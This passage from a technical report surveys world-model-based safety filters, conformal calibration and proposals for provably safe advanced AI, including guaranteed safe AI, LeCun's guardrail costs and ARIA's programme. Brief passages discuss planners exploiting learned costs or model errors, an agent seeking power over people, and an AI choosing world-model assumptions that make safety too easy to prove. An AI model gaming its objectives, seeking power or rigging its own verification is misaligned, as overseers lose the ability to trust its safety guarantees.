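Nath and colleagues tested SLS² on three simulated tasks, with 35 random starts and goals for each. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must avoid a range of joint angles. In Cube, a gripper carrying a cube must stay below 9 centimeters. In Rope, two arms must move a rope over a bump without touching it. These are the shares of runs that never broke the constraint:

| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
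|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94.29% | 100% |
| Same constraints, no tube | 100% | 30.56% | 69.44% |
| Latent reachability filter | 100% | 0% | 37.14% |
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54.29% |

The comparison with the planner that has no tube is the most informative, because both planners use the same world model and constraint checker. On Cube, adding the tube raised the safety rate from 31% to 94%, so allowing for model error clearly helped. The comparison with the reachability filter is harder to interpret, because a better-trained filter might have done much better. On Rope, the filter did no better than having no constraints, and Nath and colleagues report that its value function failed to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

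With no failures in 35 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10% at the 95% confidence level. With two failures, as in Cube, it could be as high as 19%. SLS² also reached the goal safely in all the Reacher runs, 94% of the Cube runs and 89% of the Rope runs.

The team also used two real robot arms to move a real rope, but with the basic planner, which had no tubes or safety constraints. SLS² took 0.36 seconds to plan each step in Cube and 0.65 seconds in Rope, where the training data had 20 steps per second. These delays are a problem for a real robot because, unlike a simulator, it can't pause mid-motion to wait for the planner. Most of the planning time comes from the basic optimization, since removing the tube in Cube saved only 0.014 seconds per step.

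### Overlap between safe and dangerous actions

The constraint checker in SLS² uses the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels. If that latent state omits an obstacle, no tube around the state can keep the robot away from the obstacle. Mootz and colleagues measured the effect of such omissions in a maze where a ball had to avoid walls and a movable block. They call an action a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

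The overlap can be computed from only a log of actions labeled safe or hazardous, unlike the fiber defect. The calculation sorts similar latent states into 100 groups and similar actions into nine. Each cell pairs one group of latent states with one group of actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous transition.

In the cart's earlier log, holding speed at cell 4 was safe 95 times and led to a crash five times. Suppose the log also contains 100 safe transitions at cell 1. If the encoder drops the speed, the 95 safe transitions at cell 4 share a cell with the five crashes, so the overlap is 95 of the 195 safe transitions, or 49%. The overlap is zero if the encoder keeps the speed.

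The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the logged hazards. Suppose cell j contains aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. The filter must refuse every cell where bⱼ ≥ 1, so it also refuses the aⱼ safe transitions in each of those cells. The overlap is these transitions' share of all safe transitions. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

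Mootz and colleagues compared three places to get the latent state from. Each filter used a trained classifier, which can make finer distinctions than one decision per cell, and they calibrated all three to accept at most 2% of hazards:

| | World model | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
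| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that stalled | 61% | 68% | 22% |

The last two rows come from runs in which a planner controlled the ball and the filter checked its actions. In these runs the filter with the separate encoder had a slightly different classifier, which refused 19.4% of safe actions instead of 16.1%.

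The separate encoder let the planner finish far more often but did not reduce total collisions. With its filter, 7% of runs ended in contact with a wall or the block, compared with 4% for the filter on the ordinary world model. A stalled ball can't hit anything, which probably explains much of the difference.

The overlap also depends on how finely the latent space is divided. With 200 cells instead of 100, it fell to 84–86% for the world model and 37% for the separate encoder. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, including one that discards the block. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but not for judging a single encoder on its own. A filter that refused every cell containing a logged hazard had no misses in the log, but with the separate encoder it still accepted 1.1% to 1.3% of new hazards.

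### An average can hide the dangerous cases

All three filters met their 2% target, but the one on the world model's latent state accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. It still met the target because most hazards in the maze came from the walls. The two rates imply that the block caused at most about an eighth of all hazards. If it had caused half of them, the same classifier and threshold would have accepted at least 7.6% of hazards overall. The 2% therefore depends on the mix of hazards in the calibration data as well as on the filter.

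More data of the same kind does not help, because the average coverage is already correct. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) proves that no useful method can guarantee coverage in every sufficiently large subgroup without further assumptions. A method can still guarantee coverage for a limited list of subgroups.

An engineer who suspects that blocks are a problem can calibrate on block hazards alone, which takes at least 49 of them at the 2% level. However, this does not restore the information missing from the world model's latent state. The classifier on that state gave almost exactly the same score whether or not the block was in the way, so to catch 98% of block hazards, it would have to refuse the same actions when the path was clear. The engineer also has to think of treating blocks as a separate category.

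### Many hazards in one run

The 2% limit applies to a single hazardous proposal. If a run includes 35 of them and the filter's mistakes are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or 51%. The mistakes may not be independent. After each refusal, the maze planner draws a new set of 300 random action sequences and picks the best. Its next proposal may be a slightly different version of the same dangerous action, which the filter could wrongly accept.

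Engineers could split the risk as SLS² does. For a 5% limit over 20 hazards, each hazard again gets 0.25%, which requires 399 calibration hazards. Mootz and colleagues had 598, taking only one from each recorded run to keep them independent. At nearly the same level, 0.2%, they report that the share of safe actions the filter refuses rises from 16% to 28% with the separate encoder, and from 30% to 67% with the world model's latent state. A limit that covers a whole run is therefore practical only with a good encoder.

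### A controller that changes its own data

Calibration data describe the errors that occurred under one controller. A new controller visits different states, as with the conformal shield for TaxiNet, and can make larger errors common. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct a system that goes from always safe to certain to fail when the controller changes.

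The system starts with its position x between 0 and 1, and it is safe while x is at least 0. The model predicts that x changes at rate u, where u is the control, but x actually changes at rate −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction. The engineers collect two-second runs with u fixed at −0.3. This moves the system away from zero, so every run is safe, and in 90% of the runs the model error stays below 1.34.

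They then build a robust barrier controller that allows for an error of 1.34. It applies a control of at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which the model predicts will push the system away from zero. The real system moves toward zero instead, and every run crosses it within 1.2 seconds. The model error exceeds 1.34 in every run, so the bound's coverage falls from 90% to zero. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but the problem is general, because a controller designed from an error bound also affects the errors that the bound has to cover.

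The problem also arises when people react to a robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car. The planner needs a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that contains the true path 90% of the time. A radius calibrated only once, at the start, almost never contained the true path after the car changed its driving. Binny and Dixit (*Who Moved My Distribution?*, 2025) call this an endogenous distribution shift and also recalibrate repeatedly in response.

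Recalibration alone is always one step behind, because the new data describe the controller that the engineers are about to replace. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin for the largest change that the next controller could cause. If the current radius is r and the new data call for a smaller radius q, the next radius is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ),

where κ limits how much the errors can change per unit change in the radius. In a simulation with six drones, r started at 8 meters, the data called for 1.31 and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or 3.8 meters, and after five rounds it was about 1 meter. The true paths stayed inside the radius at least 90% of the time throughout. There were no collisions, but the simpler methods had none either, so this test shows better coverage and efficiency rather than greater safety.

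The theorem gives a guarantee for each new controller before it runs. It requires a first controller that is already safe and a bound on how sharply the real system responds to changes in control. The theoretical version of this bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. The theorem also requires new runs for every controller, 200 or 1,000 per round in these simulations. SLS² uses none of this. Applying the theorem to a robot that works from images would first require a bound on how sharply the encoder's output responds to physical changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes another approach and reweights the old calibration data to match what the new policy is expected to produce.

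### Adjusting the threshold while the system runs

Adaptive conformal methods do not assume exchangeability at all. They widen the error bound after a mistake and narrow it after a correct prediction. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* applies this to a latent reachability filter. Before each step, the filter predicts a lower bound on the next safety value, and afterwards it checks whether the new value fell below the bound. It then updates its error level αₜ by the rule

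αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ × (α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, λ is the learning rate and errₜ is 1 after a mistake and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ makes the filter more cautious. In one experiment α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05, so a mistake lowered αₜ by 0.04 and a correct prediction raised it by 0.01. The two balance when one prediction in five is wrong.

For any sequence of observations, however the controller or the environment changes, the average error rate over T steps differs from α by at most

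(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (Tλ).

If αₜ starts at 0.2, this is 17/T, so the error rate is at most 21.7% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 100. The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen, so a robot could predict correctly on empty floor and make all its mistakes next to obstacles. The paper calls this a soft safety guarantee.

In a Safety Gymnasium task, a simulated car drove toward goals among obstacles for 1,000 steps per run. The learned safety value was negative for an average of 140 steps per run with a fixed threshold, 54 with the adaptive filter at α = 0.5, and 20 with the adaptive filter at α = 0.1. The car reached 0.8 goals per run at α = 0.1, compared with 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 5.92 with no filter.

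These figures count negative safety values, not collisions, and the filter learns from the same values. The filter can correct a model whose predictions disagree with later observations, but only if the disagreement appears in the latent state. The world model in the maze did not represent the block, so an adaptive filter on its latent state would have had no disagreement to correct until the ball hit the block.

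## Proposals to prove advanced AI safe from a world model

The filters and planners covered so far each protect one robot from hazards that people identified in advance. Two proposals would use a world model to make much more capable AI systems safe. In the first, a verifier has to prove that a system is safe according to the model. In the second, the system uses the model to plan its own actions and penalizes predicted danger.

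### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a system as "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm will never occur. The world model can be any mathematical description, including one that people write by hand.

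Proponents argue that testing alone is not enough for advanced AI, because testers can miss failures and conditions change after testing. They also argue that without a world model, a proof can cover only a system's outputs, not what those outputs cause. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, covered the system's advice but not whether the aircraft would collide.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column explains what a proof would establish at each level:

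| Level | World model | Meaning of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | The outputs have a certain property |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The system is safe in the simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science | The risk is low across the generated models, weighted by how plausible each is |
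| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The system is safe if the experts missed nothing important |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | The physical system is safe if the laws apply and the data about its starting conditions are right |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | The property holds whatever the world is like |

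Most of the latent world models in the earlier sections are at Level 1. A proof about one of them covers the physical system only if a separate result bounds the model's error. The transfer theorems for latent barriers are meant to provide such a bound.

Level 2 would account for uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose the data give 90% weight to a model in which a cart's brakes fail 1% of the time and 10% to one in which they fail half the time. The average failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%, compared with 1% under the more plausible model alone. Calculating such weights exactly is usually intractable, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximating them with neural networks, which should get closer to the correct weights with more computation. But more computation won't reveal the risk from wet tracks if none of the models includes them.

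At Level 4, a sound abstraction must include everything the physical system could do. The latent models by Reed and colleagues have a similar property for small simulated systems, but they rely on data and smoothness assumptions instead of physical laws. Even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells, which researchers must infer from observations.

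They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. They propose instead to list a range of possible behaviors and require the system to be safe for all of them. This is sound if the range is wide enough, but it can make the system very cautious: the cart may have to move very slowly if a person might step onto the track at any moment.

### Can a world model be accurate enough?

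An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of 0.1%, the guarantee is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 0.001%. The formula does not provide a way to find ε, which is difficult to measure for a learned model, especially in situations that the training data do not cover.

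They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This is plausible for the effects the plan depends on, but a safety proof also has to cover side effects, which the system may not need to predict. The system's own model could also be accurate without a person being able to audit it.

Their last reply is that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That helps when people can read the assumptions, but it helps much less at Level 1, where they are spread across a network's weights.

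### Guardrail costs in a planner

Yann LeCun (2022) set out the other proposal in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is now executive chairman of the startup AMI Labs, according to Brown University (2026). In slides from a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". His agent would score the predicted results of a plan before acting on it, instead of relying on trained habits.

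Slides by LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, show the current version. A world model predicts the latent states z₁ to zₙ that would follow from a sequence of actions. A guardrail cost G scores each predicted state for danger, and a task cost T scores the last one. Wollowski (2024), in a lecture summary of the 2022 paper, explains that the agent adds its costs together with weights and searches for the actions with the lowest total. With one guardrail of weight w, the total is

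T(zₙ) + w × [G(z₁) + G(z₂) + … + G(zₙ)].

Adding the costs together lets the planner trade safety for task performance. Suppose a risky plan has a task cost of 2 and guardrail costs that add up to 0.5, while a safe plan has a task cost of 8 and no guardrail cost. The planner chooses the risky plan unless the guardrail weight w is at least 12. LeCun also describes the search as "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests a hard limit. A hard limit would rule out this trade-off, but it would still apply only to predicted latent states.

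The optimization therefore finds a plan that the guardrail rates as safe based on the model's predictions. The plan is safe in reality only if the latent state includes the hazard, the predictions are accurate, and the guardrail detects danger in states that may be new to it. LeCun considers the ability of JEPAs to ignore irrelevant and unpredictable details a strength. But a detail that hardly matters for prediction can matter for safety, like the block that the maze's world model left out.

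The 2022 paper also requires the basic cost, which LeCun calls the intrinsic cost, to be immutable, so that learning cannot make the agent's behavior drift. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the things this cost would penalize. In a comment on his essay about the paper, AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes asks how a fixed cost can depend on latent variables that keep changing as the encoder learns. Suppose the cost treats the seventh latent number as temperature. After more training, that number might track brightness, and the unchanged cost would then penalize the wrong thing.

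Engineers could freeze the encoder, but it would stop learning, or update the guardrail whenever the encoder changes, but the guardrail would no longer be immutable. A separate, frozen safety encoder would avoid both problems, although the system would still need to predict that encoder's future outputs. Similarly, a robot with a thermometer would still need to predict the temperature its actions would produce in order to plan.

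In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that LeCun never specifies a cost that would make an advanced agent controllable or kind. LeCun's paper suggests costs for things like hunger and pain, but Byrnes argues that these would give the agent a reason to seek power over people who could cause its hunger or pain. If the cost is instead learned from human ratings, a planner will exploit its mistakes, because it searches for whatever scores well. For example, an agent rewarded for happy people might make strange videos that the rating network wrongly scores as extremely happy.

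Byrnes argues this without an experiment, but a simple planner can exploit a model's errors too. When the simulated vehicle had only a color camera, it parked on the hot plate because its model predicted no failure there.

The planning demonstrations in LeCun's 2026 slides provide little evidence about guardrails. The diagram for one robot planner, DINO-WM, includes only the distance to a target state. The version of SLS² without a tube is a closer test because it applied a learned safety constraint to predicted latent states. It kept far fewer Cube and Rope runs safe than the full version, so guardrails probably also need calibrated error margins.

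### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical systems. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites a historical failure rate of about 50% for Mars missions, with software responsible for roughly 20% of the risk. If verification eliminated every software failure, the failure rate would fall only to about 40%.

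Most serious AI threats involve people, who are much harder to model than a lander. Dickson considers what it would take to prove a DNA sequence harmless. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting conditions would also be hard to measure. Google researchers' map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain at the same resolution would take up about a million times as much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise calls the biology required "wildly past the state of the art".

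Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson that engineers should design systems to be easy to verify. For example, a DNA synthesizer could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a safety authority. Engineers would then only have to prove that nobody can bypass the signature check, and would not need to simulate a human body. This answers much of the objection about simulation, but the authority still has to judge which sequences are safe.

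Omohundro also points out that a proof does not always require a simulation. For an ideal mass on a spring, the energy ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, so a mass held still 10 centimeters from its resting point and then released can never move farther away than that. This holds only while the spring follows the equation and nobody pushes the mass.

In his other example, software could prove that an AI-designed bridge follows the reliable design rules engineers already have. Another commenter objects that those rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a flaw the rules allow. Omohundro agrees that current practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and proposes proving safety against every attack in a specified class, which requires someone to specify that class correctly.

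Dickson also objects that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the actual machine matches the design. In response, Omohundro proposes tamper-sensing hardware that erases its cryptographic keys if someone interferes with it. This would help, but people would still need evidence that the factory built the hardware correctly. Omohundro accepts that proofs cannot prevent physical failures in general, and says the aim is to bound their probability and limit the damage.

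The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Dickson says that advocates mostly want failure rates of zero, but the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues also allows bounds on probability. Dickson also expects verification to keep improving the safety of cars and drones. The main disagreement is about how much of the danger from advanced AI can be controlled with simple, verifiable devices. A signature check can protect a synthesizer, but no similar device exists for everything a general-purpose AI might do. One commenter argues that proving a program secure against attack is realistic, but proving that it will never harm any other system would require a description of everything it might affect.

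### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest test of these ideas described here, a £59 million programme originally directed by Dalrymple. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to Nora Ammann's current programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the original plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

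General-purpose AI then improved faster than ARIA had expected. The agency cancelled a planned £18 million investment in specialized machine learning and moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected new frontier models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

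ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. The earlier projects on physical systems will continue to their planned end. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

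ARIA attributes the change to urgency and faster feedback, not to a failure to model the physical world. Still, verification already has a strong record in the new priority area. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Models of programs are also much more accurate than models of kitchens or roads, although hardware faults can still violate their assumptions.

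The programme's more ambitious theory work aims to support models whose state spaces need not be finite, discrete or even finite-dimensional, and which can combine known dynamics with neural networks. This would let engineers state and check more kinds of guarantee, but it would not show that a particular encoder had kept every variable that matters for safety.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

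Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that strong guarantees for software required a lot of specialist labor, and suggested that AI could do much of it. Omohundro reported the same year that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. It now does, which makes verification much easier. People don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small, trusted program can check every step.

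Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of an AI verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. No fast method can therefore handle every case unless P = NP, but useful proofs may still be possible. Checking ACAS Xu was also NP-complete, and Reluplex still proved many properties. For neural networks that control physical systems, Ammann suggests training another network to act as a certificate, such as a barrier function, which takes less computation to check than to find.

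A correct proof can still start from a false model. If the cart's world model includes the assumption that the brakes always work, an AI can prove that the cart never crashes, and the checker will accept the proof even if the real track is wet and the brakes may fail. Training an AI on accepted proofs makes it harder to cheat at the proof itself, but if the AI also writes the model, it could succeed by choosing assumptions that make safety too easy to prove. Ammann recognizes that as proof search scales up, trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

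Ammann also wants systems to check, while they run, whether new observations fit the world model. This check could detect the wet track as soon as the cart braked and failed to slow down, although by then it might be too late to stop. It could also miss hidden dangers, such as the overheating wax.
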